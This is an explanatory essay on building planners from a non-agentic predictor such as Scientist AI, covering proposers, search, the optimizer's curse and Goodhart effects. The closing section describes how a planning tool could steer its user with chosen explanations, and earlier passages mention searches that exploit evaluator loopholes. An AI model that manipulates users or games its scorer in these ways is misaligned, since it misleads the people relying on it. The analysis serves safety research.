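A kitchen robot can take any of ten actions at each step and needs twelve steps to lay a table. A program that listed every twelve-step plan would propose 10¹² of them. At a thousand forecasts a second, the predictor would need about 32 years to score them all.

If the predictor can evaluate single steps, the program can use it to score the ten actions, carry out the best one, observe the table again and repeat. Twelve rounds require 120 forecasts, which take about an eighth of a second at the same rate. The proposer is then just a list of ten commands, which anyone could write after reading the robot's manual.

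This saving depends on whether the predictor can recognise progress halfway through a task. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* points out that a check that works on finished outputs may give no help in comparing unfinished ones. A forecast about one step also has to assume something about the other eleven. If the robot first opens the cupboard, the chance that the table gets laid depends on what it does next. The operator can add to the question that a competent waiter takes over after the first step, but the predictor then has to foresee what the waiter would do, so it is again doing part of the planning. In simple tasks she can avoid this by counting something herself, such as the places already laid, and asking the predictor only about that count.

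*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests a predictor that never proposes actions. The predictor is prompted to evaluate exactly the action it receives, and not to edit or recommend one. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a language model drafts an action and ordinary code lists alternatives by filling the game's command templates with objects the player has already seen. Code also lists the alternatives in MiniGrid, a game of locked doors and keys. In the two other games, which involve scientific experiments, a language model suggests the alternatives.

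The list and the predictor together weren't enough to do well in ALFWorld. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a version that had no memory of earlier games and based its forecasts on the language model's general knowledge completed 42.5% of 134 chores, compared with 33.6% for an agent that acted without forecasts. With GPT-5.4, the version with forecasts did no better than the agent without them (44.8% compared with 46.3%). Success rose to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.1% with GPT-5.4 once the system could learn rules about the game and check them against later observations.

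In one chore, the player was holding a mug that it had to cool, and the fridge was across the kitchen. The predictor without rules predicted that the cooling command would work from where the player stood. The command did nothing, and the player ran out of turns before it could recover. With a learned rule, the program sent the player to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. Any enumerator would list walking to the fridge as an option, so the difficulty was in predicting that the walk was necessary.

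However, the learned rules improved the plans as well as the forecasts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better forecasts. The system can chain the rules into a short plan and take its first step, even if that step isn't on the list. In MiniGrid, when Wang and colleagues kept the rules but stopped them from supplying steps, success fell, most of all in the version that needed a long chain.

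### Where do lists and single steps fail?

Choosing one step at a time fails when a necessary early step looks useless. In *SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026), a robot had to uncover or move objects at the back of a cluttered shelf. The robot can push an object left, right or back, or pull it forward, so with 16 objects it has 64 possible actions at each of up to twelve steps. Moving a can at the side may reveal nothing but make room to move the box that hides the target.

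When the planner scored single actions, it succeeded in 70.6% of simulated trials. Looking two steps ahead raised this to 80.8%. Looking three steps ahead gave 81.5% for roughly one and a half times the computation of two steps, and four gave 81.1% for roughly twice the computation. Two steps were nearly enough for this shelf task, but other tasks may need more. For the kitchen robot, scoring every pair of actions before each step takes about 1,200 forecasts in all, and scoring every triple takes about 12,000. If nothing measurable improves until the twelfth step, the search again requires 10¹² forecasts.

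A list can also lack the action that the task requires. Some shelves were so crowded that no push or pull could clear a path to the target. Lifting an object out would have worked, but it wasn't one of the four actions. Raj and Xiao classed 4.8% of all trials as failures of this kind. Whoever writes the list can easily fix such a gap once they notice it.

The operator can't write a plan into the list if it needs an idea she hasn't had. An enumerator can still reach such a plan if it is a combination of listed actions, but the plan is then one among billions, and she has to hope that the forecasts improve as the search gets closer to it.

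### What does a language model add?

A language model has learned from a lot of text about how people do things, so most of its proposals are at least sensible. This prior raises p in the formula. If a thousand of the kitchen robot's 10¹² plans would get the table laid, a plan drawn at random has a one in a billion chance of working. A language model whose plans work one time in a hundred is ten million times more likely to propose a working plan, and no operator could make up that difference by running more forecasts.

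The gain is much smaller where rules already produce decent candidates. In SCOUT, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads a description of the shelf and suggests up to three groups of objects, with a direction for each. It is prompted not to predict physics or choose the final plan. Code adds a few actions from geometric rules, such as pulling forward the object in front of the target. A search program then tries action sequences in a learned world model, and the robot performs the first action of the best sequence.

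Raj and Xiao kept the world model and search budget fixed and removed the language model. Success fell from 80.8% to 74.6%, with reported uncertainties of 3.5 and 3.9 points, so chance may account for some of the difference. When they instead kept the proposals, scoring and budget fixed and substituted another world model, success was 72.8%. On this task, replacing the world model lowered success slightly more than removing the language model did, and the rules alone achieved over nine tenths of the full system's success rate.

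Asking the same language model for more candidates can add little. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* reports results for one to sixteen candidates per step in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text game about laboratory work. The world model, memory, final controller and underlying language model (Gemma-4-26B-A4B) stayed the same.

| | ALFWorld, 134 tasks | ScienceWorld, 90 tasks |
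|---|---|---|
| Agent without forecasts (ReAct) | 20.1% | 31.1% |
| 1 candidate | 60.4% | 43.3% |
| 2 candidates | 59.7% | 38.9% |
| 4 candidates | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| 8 candidates | 65.7% | 46.7% |
| 16 candidates | 64.2% | 42.2% |

With eight candidates instead of one, the system solved seven more tasks in ALFWorld and three more in ScienceWorld. It already had most of its lead over the agent without forecasts when it used a single candidate, so most of that lead came from other parts of the system. For example, the final controller can write its own action, though it did so in at most 6% of decisions. Eight suggestions from one model in one situation are also likely to resemble each other, whereas the formula assumes they are independent. The full system took 6.72 seconds per step on two graphics processors, while the agent without forecasts took 0.51.

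A longer list of candidates did help when the player could attempt each task five times. The player solved 68.9% of the ScienceWorld tasks at least once with sixteen candidates, compared with 58.9% with one.

The researchers also tested whether it was more useful to improve the proposals or the forecasts. The planner could read notes on its past successes and failures, which affected both the candidates and the final choice, and the world model could read records of how the game had behaved. In ScienceWorld, the planner's notes alone raised success from 38.9% to 44.4%, while the world model's records alone lowered it to 36.7%. In ALFWorld, the planner's notes lowered success from 56.7% to 49.3%, while the world model's records raised it to 68.7%. So the relative importance of the proposer and the predictor can vary between environments, even within one system.

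### What does revision add?

So far the proposer has received no scores for its suggestions. If the scaffold passes the scores back, the proposer can use them to try again, and p may rise from one round to the next.

If a program proposes three rounds of 30 plans and each plan has a 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one of the 90 works is 60%. If the program learns enough from the scores to triple that chance each round, from 1% to 3% and then 9%, the probability is 98%. The tripling is an invented figure, and scores can also lead a proposer in the wrong direction.

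The clearest experiment on this from 2026 is in *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues). Its world model takes a picture of the current scene and a description of an action, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", and predicts a numerical summary of the next picture. A plan's score is the squared distance between the predicted summary at its end and the summary of a goal picture, so lower scores are better.

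The usual proposer for such a model is the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences, scores them with the world model, and shifts its sampling towards those with the best scores. Song and colleagues replaced it with a large language model. The language model is given pictures of the start and the goal, writes several plans in words, receives only a score for each, and can revise them. After the last round, the plan with the best score is carried out. The experiment compares three proposers, using the same world model to score their plans. In the table, the number in brackets is how many plans the world model simulated per task.

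| Task | Cross-entropy method | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, simple navigation | 95.8% (9,000) | 100.0% (90) | 91.3% (8) |
| PointMaze, pushing a ball through a maze | 56.2% (9,000) | 31.2% (90) | 26.1% (24) |
| RoboCasa, reaching with a robot arm | 40.6% (54,000) | 53.1% (80) | 17.4% (96) |
| DROID, a score for robot actions | 40.2 (4,500) | 36.2 (40) | 44.7 (48) |

The language models needed about a hundredth of the simulations, and sometimes far fewer. They did clearly worse in PointMaze, where the actions are forces and a plan needs the right numbers as well as the right direction. Song and colleagues acknowledge room for improvement on tasks that demand precise control. Claude Opus 5's lead on the robot arm is less certain than it looks, because the figure it beat has a standard error of 8.7 points. All the plans were short, with at most six predicted steps.

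The cross-entropy method also revises its proposals based on scores, so revision alone doesn't explain why the language models used fewer simulations. Much of the reduction must come from their ability to interpret the pictures and propose sensible plans. GPT-6 Astra's result on Wall supports this, because the model had only one round of eight proposals and no chance to revise them. However, the cross-entropy method always had its full budget, so we can't tell how badly it would have done with only 90 simulations. The simulation counts also leave out the language models' own computation, which is probably far more than that of a world model with 0.8 billion parameters.

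The table also doesn't show which language model is the better proposer, because the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 up to 30 proposals a round and up to three rounds, but gave GPT-6 Astra mostly eight proposals and often a single round. A fair test of proposer strength would give a weak and a strong language model the same budget and the same evaluator. *Large Language Monkeys* comes closest to this, but it used a perfect check on the answers.

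### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The most striking results from this kind of search are in mathematics and computer science. In 2023, FunSearch used a language model to search for programs that solve mathematical problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites it as a forerunner of current systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. Its user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and a function that scores programs. A language model proposes changes to the code, the scoring function runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

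AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries entirely while running an already trained language model, without training it on the problem, according to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026). *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) says that AlphaEvolve's developers reported applications to data-centre scheduling, circuit design, language model training and matrix multiplication.

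The Zarankiewicz problem shows why the approach suits mathematics. It asks for the largest number of ones that fit in a grid of zeros and ones without creating a forbidden pattern. In the simplest version, no four ones may sit at the corners of a rectangle. A 3 × 3 grid can hold six ones, with the zeros along a diagonal, but adding a seventh always completes a rectangle. In larger grids, the best arrangement is much harder to find. Researchers built an AlphaEvolve-style search on the open-source program OpenEvolve and found new bounds.

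A computer can check any proposed grid by counting the ones and testing every rectangle, so 100,000 useless grids from the language model would waste only computing time. Because this check is exact, the coverage formula applies almost as written, and revision keeps raising p.

These evaluators measured results rather than forecasting them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve runs programs and uses the results in place of human or model judgement, so the search can continue for a long time without building on a language model's mistakes. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that this method works only in fields that have such evaluators. The parcel firm needs a forecast because it can't measure a parcel's arrival before sending it. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that a language model's proposals can contain plans nobody had thought of,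 but not that a predictor could pick them out.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) casts some doubt on how much the repeated revision contributes. If simpler methods do as well, more of the success is due to the language model's prior and the evaluator.

Even an exact evaluator needs a good score. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that without a smooth score, one that rewards partial progress, the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes in the evaluator. The kitchen robot had the same problem, since a search has no feedback to guide it if it gets a signal only when it succeeds. A predictor that returns probabilities could help. If a change raises a plan's forecast from 0.01 to 0.03, the plan is still bad, but the proposer gets feedback that the change was an improvement.

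In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an AlphaEvolve project in algebraic geometry, the most time-consuming work was revising the scoring and related design choices until they matched the mathematical goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, found that the way a user naturally states a problem often doesn't suit the search. A language model can list plans for the operator, but she still has to decide what counts as a good one. Each round of revision also gives the proposer another chance to raise the score without improving the plan. A score based on a forecast can also be wrong in ways that a count of ones in a grid cannot.

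## How accurate must the predictor be when its scores choose the plan?

Passing a bad plan is a worse error than rejecting a good one, because a bad plan can ruin the whole attempt, while a wrong rejection only means the operator needs some extra proposals. When good plans are rare, most of the plans that pass can be bad even if the evaluator passes only a small fraction of the bad ones.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 proposed plans work, and the evaluator passes 90% of the working plans and 5% of the others. It then passes 90 working plans and 495 failing ones, so only 15% of the passed plans work, although the evaluator classified 95% of all 10,000 correctly. If it passes only 0.1% of the failing plans, about ten of them pass, and 90% of the passed plans work.

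The table gives the share of passed plans that work, for an evaluator that always passes 90% of the working ones.

| Useless plans that pass | 1 plan in 10 works | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 8% |

When working plans are rare, a proposer that is ten times worse requires a false-pass rate about ten times lower for the same result. An operator with a poor proposer therefore needs a more accurate predictor as well as more forecasts, although she might infer from the coverage formula that more forecasts would be enough.

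How low the rate must be also depends on how serious a failure is. If 15% of the plans that passed work and the operator can try ten of them, she has about an 80% chance of at least one success, assuming that the plans fail independently. A kitchen robot can clear the table and start again, but the bakery's dispatcher has only one morning and one set of lorries, so she needs a rate closer to the one in the bottom row.

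### The optimizer's curse

Most of the planners described so far choose the plan with the highest score. Errors raise some scores and lower others, and a plan is more likely to be chosen if its error raised its score. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through a simple example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each gets a score with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With four options the highest averages 1.03, and with ten it averages 1.54. Someone who always picks the option with the highest score will therefore expect a gain, but the average gain is zero.

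The general proof requires only that each plan's score is right on average. The winning plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan but is worth no more. Its error (score minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best plan's error, which averages zero. So on average, the winning plan's score is at least as high as its true value.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The best option gets the highest score 73% of the time, and the winning score is on average 0.54 too high. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the best option gets the highest score 92% of the time, and the average overestimate falls to 0.21. The original paper gave the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05, so the curse fades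 more slowly than that paper indicated.

### How much is the winning plan worth?

A disappointed operator may still have chosen well. To see how well, suppose that the true values of the proposed plans have spread s around an average of zero, and that the predictor's errors have spread t. Both follow the normal distribution, and "spread" means standard deviation. If the operator takes the best-scoring of N plans, its expected true value is

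m_N · s² / √(s² + t²)

where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.51 for N = 100.

Each score is a true value plus an error, so the scores vary more than the true values do. Their standard deviation is √(s² + t²), so the highest of N scores averages m_N times that. True values account for s²/(s² + t²) of the variance in the scores, and a plan's expected true value is only that fraction of its score. Multiplying the average highest score by this fraction gives the formula.

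The table below gives the results for s = 1 and 100 plans. Its last column shows how often the predictor would put two random plans in the right order.

| Error spread t | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 85% |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 75% |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 65% |

Even a poor predictor helps if its errors behave like this. When errors are twice as large as the real differences between plans (t = 2), the winning plan's score is five times its real value, but that value, 1.12, is still better than about 87% of what the proposer produces. Searching more plans is a weak substitute for accuracy. With t = 2, the operator would need more than 10,000 plans to match the result of searching 100 plans with t = 1.

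*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives essentially the same result for systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the one that scored best. The paper points out that a version of this result is known in animal breeding, where if a farmer breeds from the heaviest animals, the next generation gains only the inherited part of their extra weight.

The paper also considers a harmful change whose measured effect has a random error as large as the harm. If the error is normally distributed, the change looks beneficial about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too favourable by an average of 1.53 times the harm.

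### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that errors average zero, are equally large for every plan, and are unrelated to one another and to the plans' true values. It also assumes that the proposer wrote its list before seeing any scores.

Departures from these assumptions don't always hurt the operator. If the predictor expects too little traffic everywhere, all the dispatcher's forecasts will be too high by similar amounts, and the fourth plan may still be the best. Smith and Winkler give the case of two equally good options, where each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen score is too high 75% of the time, because it is too high whenever at least one of the two scores is. If both options always have the same error, the chosen score is too high only half the time and is right on average. A predictor therefore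 needs to be accurate mainly about the differences between plans.

Other departures are more damaging. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) uses a similar error model to study two world models that plan from images, and lists where the error model fails. The world models' errors have a nonzero average, depend on the action, and grow with distance from the training data. The planner also uses predicted costs to choose later candidates. A proposer that revises its plans after seeing their scores does the same, so it can move towards plans that score well only because of prediction errors, as well as towards good plans.

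The paper proves a bound that does not require the errors to be independent. If large errors are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with spread σ, the plan with the best score is worse than the best of the N plans by at most 2σ√(2 log N) on average. This is about 6σ for 100 plans and 8.6σ for 10,000. The factor of two arises because the chosen plan's score can be too high while the best plan's score is too low. *World Action Planner* (2026), which is about robots, has the same factor in its bound, along with a term for mistakes in ranking the predicted outcomes.

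Neither the formula nor this bound covers a predictor that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. Suppose that t is 0.5, except that one plan in 1,000 gets a score that is 10 too high. A list of 10 plans almost never includes such a plan, and its winner is worth 1.4 on average. With 100 plans, the winner is worth 2.0 on average. With 1,000 plans, the average falls to 1.2, because the list has a 63% chance of including an overrated plan, and if it does, an overrated plan will almost certainly win.

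### False treasures and the Bayesian remedy

Bengio and colleagues discuss such plans in their 2025 paper. A model trained to find the single most likely explanation of its data can be confident where it should be unsure. Anyone who optimises against that model may then find what the paper calls "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality.

Suppose the bakery's dispatcher considers a tunnel that no lorry in her records has used. The records fit two explanations equally well: drivers don't know about the tunnel, or it is too low for lorries. A plan that uses the tunnel has a 0.96 chance of getting bread to all forty shops by seven if the first explanation is true, and a 0.04 chance if the second is. The inland road has a 0.80 chance either way. A model that uses only the first explanation scores the tunnel at 0.96, so the dispatcher chooses it, and the lorries get stuck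 if that explanation is wrong. A model that averages over both explanations scores the tunnel at 0.50, so she takes the inland road.

On a long list, many plans may be like the tunnel. A model that uses only one explanation each time will overrate some of them and underrate others, and an operator who picks the plan with the highest score will favor the overrated ones.

Averaging over explanations therefore helps counter the curse as well as limit the Predictor's overconfidence. Smith and Winkler's remedy was also Bayesian. They proposed combining each score with a prior estimate of what such options are worth, then choosing the option with the highest resulting expectation. If every error has the same spread, this shrinks all scores by the same fraction, which corrects the operator's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable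 than others. Suppose one plan scores 3 with an error spread of 2, another scores 2 with an error spread of 0.5, and s is 1. The corrected scores are 0.6 and 1.6, so the second plan now ranks higher.

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the plans it gives a 0.7 chance of success do succeed. Calibration is part of what would make Scientist AI trustworthy, but it also helps an operator choose plans, even for harmful ends, which is awkward for the safety case. Calibration alone isn't enough to rank plans, though. A predictor that returns 0.01 for every plan is calibrated if 1% of the plans work, but it doesn't help the operator find them. She also needs forecasts that differ between good and bad plans, and a Predictor close to the full Bayesian posterior would provide these as far as its data allowed.

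### What averaging cannot correct

Smith and Winkler's remedy removes the inflation only if the prior is right, and Ben-Haim asks where the prior's probabilities come from. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's condition that one has to know how uncertain the scores and the true values are. Suppose an operator assumes that the plans' true values have a standard deviation s of 1 when it is really 0.5, and the scores' errors have a standard deviation t of 1. She cuts every score in half when she should cut it to a fifth, so her corrected scores are two and a half times what they should be. She ranks the plans in the same order as she would with the right prior, but she may adopt one whose cost exceeds its true benefit.

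Scientist AI's prior favours theories with short descriptions, and a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Bengio and colleagues leave open both how to choose that language and whether the Bayesian approach depends too much on the choice. If the true explanation gets almost no weight, averaging over the others won't reveal the danger. For example, the dispatcher's two explanations would both be wrong if the tunnel were closed for repairs.

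The Bayesian remedy can't supply missing data. The forecast of 0.50 for the tunnel reflects the predictor's uncertainty, but it doesn't tell the dispatcher whether her lorries will fit. If they would, she has rejected the best plan because of an average. Only a measurement of the tunnel can settle whether they fit, and a predictor that returns probabilities can't take one. The remedy therefore protects an operator from confident mistakes about unfamiliar plans, but gives her little help in recognising which of those plans are good.

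*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveyed papers that use a predictive model to choose a policy, and found that most judge the chosen policy with the same model. Only three papers (6%) allowed for uncertainty in the model by planning for unfavourable values near their estimates, which still depends on the basic form of the model being right. Another eleven (21%) tested their prediction model on held-out data but did not use those data to judge the policy.

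Testing the forecasts alone isn't enough, because optimisation can exploit a model's errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains this problem and describes a method that keeps the test outcomes away from the optimiser, then reweights them to estimate how the chosen policy would have done. The method only works if the records contain enough cases in which somebody acted as the policy recommends, and nobody in the dispatcher's records ever took the tunnel.

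### What happens when operators search harder?

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this question with language models in 2022. They trained a reward model to imitate a fixed scorer, which they used in place of human judgement, then optimised answers to score well on the reward model. As they optimised harder, the reward model's ratings kept rising, but the fixed scorer's ratings rose and then fell. Their experiments dealt with learned preferences about text, but more recent experiments have shown similar failures in planning.

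*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested robot planners with scorers trained on human preferences. As the planners searched harder, the true return fell on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, the return held steady or improved on all but one task, so the search alone does not explain most of the declines. The scorer trained on 300 human labels failed fastest.

The paper distinguishes two patterns. On a drawer task, the scorer's estimate rose sharply as the true return fell, so the planner was evidently reaching states that the scorer overrated. On another task, and with the human labels, the estimate fell along with the true return. The researchers think the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at the time but no longer did when it planned again. They call this the optimizer's curse in a closed loop.

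Whether search helped depended on how much true return the planner lost by departing from the behaviour it had copied, compared with how much it regained by choosing among the alternatives. On the window task, departing lowered true return by 0.33 standard deviations, and selection recovered between 0.7 and 1.0. On the other tasks, departing lowered it by between 0.7 and 2.2, and selection with the scorers recovered only part of that. Being far from familiar data wasn't enough to cause the failure, since search helped on the window task even though most states there lay outside the labelled data even without search.

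*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) concludes that a scorer can be checked only on the kind of plans that a search for high scores will find, and describes how to do this in a simulator. The test takes 128 candidate plans from the end of the planner's search, carries out every one, and compares the plan that the world model chose with the plans that did best. Since all the outcomes are known, the comparison can separate errors in the forecasts from faults in the measure of success. An operator without a simulator would have to try the plans in the real world.

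Searching harder for a good plan does not always exploit a predictor's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that sample plans with planners that also improve them using gradients, which search harder. With ten-step plans, the predicted reward exceeded the reward received by 2.05 to 2.19 for every planner. The paper attributes this gap to how the researchers had trained their estimate of future reward, and finds no evidence that its main method exploits the model more than sampling does. The danger of extra search seems to depend more on how much the errors vary between plans than on how sophisticated the search is.

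### Forecasting research results

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent measurements of a predictor becoming less reliable as the plans change. Their proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests changes to how small language models are trained, such as a different learning-rate schedule. Testing one suggestion means training a model, which can take 45 hours of processor time, and they estimate that testing every suggestion from one training run of the proposer would cost over $16 million. Instead, they use another language model, GPT-6-sol, as the predictor. They give it the records of 100 real experiments and ask it how much each suggestion would help. They train the proposer on these forecasts and never retrain the predictor.

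Sixteen steps into the proposer's training, the predictor ranked pairs of suggestions correctly 72% of the time, which was accurate enough to be useful. By step 128, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, because its records stayed the same while the suggestions changed. By then, training the proposer on the forecasts was pushing it toward worse suggestions.

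For example, the predictor estimated that a certain change to a model's optimiser would bring a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 on a common scale, but in a real run it brought a loss of 1.46. By step 64, the proposer had already learned to include the change in 79% of its suggestions for that family of models, up from 30%.

Lin and colleagues prevented most of this with a few real experiments. At three points in training, they ran some of the suggestions that the predictor rated highest and added the results to its records. After the first round, the harmful change fell to 8% of the suggestions for that family. The predictor's accuracy on pairs stayed between 61% and 69%, including after a fourth round in a longer run. The changing suggestions don't explain the whole difference. When the researchers scored the same suggestions at step 96, accuracy was 46% with the original records and 61% with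 the corrected ones.

The choice of experiments also mattered. With 200 real runs in each case, correcting the highest-rated suggestions led to an average improvement of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 10.84 for correcting randomly chosen ones. An operator who can run only a few trials should therefore test the plans she is about to choose, because overrated plans are concentrated among them.

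An accuracy of 61% on pairs is slightly worse than the last row of the earlier table and corresponds to errors almost three times as large as the real differences between suggestions. Even so, the trained proposer did better than GPT-6-sol, whose own suggestions averaged 6.51. So the predictor didn't need to be good at proposing experiments, or even very good at ranking them, for its forecasts to be useful. But it did need fresh results, which are easier to get for a small language model than for a plan that can be carried out only once.

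A scaffold could correct Scientist AI's Predictor in the same way, by including new results in later questions as the parcel firm's program does.

### When other people's choices decide the outcome

Much of the parcel firm's success depends on what other firms do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of problem in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. They asked language models to predict the next board, sometimes given everyone's orders and sometimes given only one player's.

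A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's. A smaller model trained on sixteen times as many examples reached 88.4% with all the orders but only 25.4% with one player's. So more data helped much more with learning the rules of the game than with predicting the opponents' intentions.

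The researchers then used the predictions to choose moves. In each round, an existing Diplomacy program proposed up to ten sets of orders for one player. The model predicted the board after each set, and ordinary code scored the prediction by counting the supply centres the player would own and adding 0.1 for every surviving unit. The player carried out the orders with the highest score. The score is a reasonable measure of progress because control of supply centres decides the game.

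When the model was given the other players' orders, the player gained more centres as the number of candidates rose. With ten candidates, the model trained on more data did nearly as well as the game's own rules engine. When the model was given only the player's own orders, adding candidates brought almost no benefit. As the number of candidates increased to 32, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept rising but the realised gain did not, which is the pattern the optimizer's curse would produce.

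Another of their tests suggests that some of the errors come from having to guess the other players' orders. They changed one player's orders in ways that did not change the resulting board. Qwen3-8B wrongly predicted a difference in 59.6% of these cases when it wasn't given the other players' orders, and in 29.4% when it was. A model that has to predict the opponents' moves may predict different ones for each candidate plan, so a plan can score higher merely because the predicted moves happened to be bad replies to it. Since these errors differ from plan to plan, choosing the highest score favors plans whose scores are too high.

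The effect was large over whole games. The researchers had the same program play ten phases inside the model and then replayed its orders in the real game. When Qwen3-8B received only the player's own orders, plans succeeded 82.8% of the time inside the model and 42.2% of the time in the real game. The program succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played the real game without predictions.

A better predictor could avoid some of this. These models output one predicted board, whereas Scientist AI's Predictor would return a probability averaged over what the opponents might do. Ni and colleagues recommend that planners use such a distribution. If secret orders are unpredictable, an honest predictor would give many plans similar chances, and the operator would gain little from ranking them but would not mistake a bad plan for an excellent one. The opponents in this experiment were fixed programs,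 but people who noticed that a rival was planning with a predictor could change their behaviour.

### Long plans and fresh observations

Errors also accumulate along a plan. If a predictor predicts each of the kitchen robot's twelve steps correctly with probability 0.95, and one mistake makes every later prediction wrong, the whole forecast is right only 54% of the time. For the whole forecast to be right 90% of the time, the probability for each step would need to be 0.991.

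Ni and colleagues measured this over five steps of Diplomacy. In one condition, the model built each prediction on its previous one. In the other, it received the true board before every step. The table shows how well the model placed the units on the fifth board, scored out of 100.

| Orders given | Model | Own predictions | True board each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Qwen3-8B | 94.1 | 97.9 |
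| Everyone's | GPT-6-Sol | 83.4 | 96.4 |
| One player's | Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | 86.5 |
| One player's | GPT-6-Sol | 53.9 | 86.6 |

Fresh observations made the most difference when the model had to predict what the opponents would do. Even then, a score of 86 is modest, because most units stay where they are. In a separate single-step test, predicting no change scored 81.5.

The last column applies to an operator who carries out one step, observes the result and then consults the predictor again. She needs less accuracy because the predictor only has to identify a promising next step, not predict twelve steps in detail. However, looking only one step ahead can miss an early move whose benefit comes later, as in the example of the robot with the cluttered shelf.

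She can also use a query of the form Q(y | x, do(a)) to ask directly about a plan's final outcome and skip the steps in between, but the predictor still has to account for everything that happens along the way. In a second test, Ni and colleagues had models predict how a price on the betting market Polymarket would move over 24 hours. Qwen3-8B got the direction right 59.0% of the time when it forecast the whole day at once and 57.0% when it went hour by hour, even though the hourly version received updates on trading activity. GPT-6-Luna, however, did much worse with direct forecasts because it too often predicted no change.

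Fresh observations don't remove the optimizer's curse, because the operator makes a new selection in every round and may pick an overrated step each time. They also can't undo a step. If the firm has already put the parcel on a plane, a better forecast an hour later comes too late to send it by train. Forecasts therefore need to be most accurate for steps the operator can't reverse, which are often also the steps for which she has the fewest past results to check against.

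## What does the missing action output still protect against?

The parcel firm's program ranks plans and books transport even though its predictor has no action outputs. Sceptics conclude that leaving out the action outputs gives no protection against a determined operator, because she can easily add the missing part. The designers of Scientist AI answer that the restriction protects against a predictor with aims of its own, and that misuse needs other remedies. The restriction might also make more work for the operator, who has to supply plans, a stated goal, observations and the means to act.

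### Is the missing part cheap to add?

The sceptics' argument predates Scientist AI and goes back to a proposal that was meant to be reassuring. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the institute took for granted that a very capable AI would be an agent, and he proposed building a "tool" instead. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring options. His standard example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

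Karnofsky observed that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all modern software, so they can have a program report its result instead of acting on it. But another programmer can put the execution step back. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay said he routinely writes programs that answer a question, then lets them act with as little human input as possible once their answers are reliable.

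Karnofsky did not claim that tools would stop people who wanted agents. He thought that a programmer who launched an agent to gain power would ignore safety theory, and that security measures were the right way to prevent such launches. One commenter doubted that restraint could last, and imagined a student in 2080 building a dangerous agent in a week with $200 of computing power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, accepted in the comments that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but thought it would not be much easier to design correctly. One difficulty is that a tool can steer its user through its explanations, even if it only displays text. Suppose a planning tool chooses whichever explanation leads the bakery's dispatcher to the decision with the best predicted outcome. It might exaggerate the ice on the bridge, because a worried dispatcher picks a safer road.

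This objection applies less to Scientist AI's Predictor, which returns a number and gets no reward for the number's effects. The claim that the missing part is easy to add also applies less to it. Karnofsky's tool finds the best action by itself, so an operator has to add only the execution. With the Predictor, she also has to add the plans and the rule for choosing among them. She can do that in a few lines of code if the options are three ways to send a parcel, but she may need a language model if a robot has a twelve-step task.

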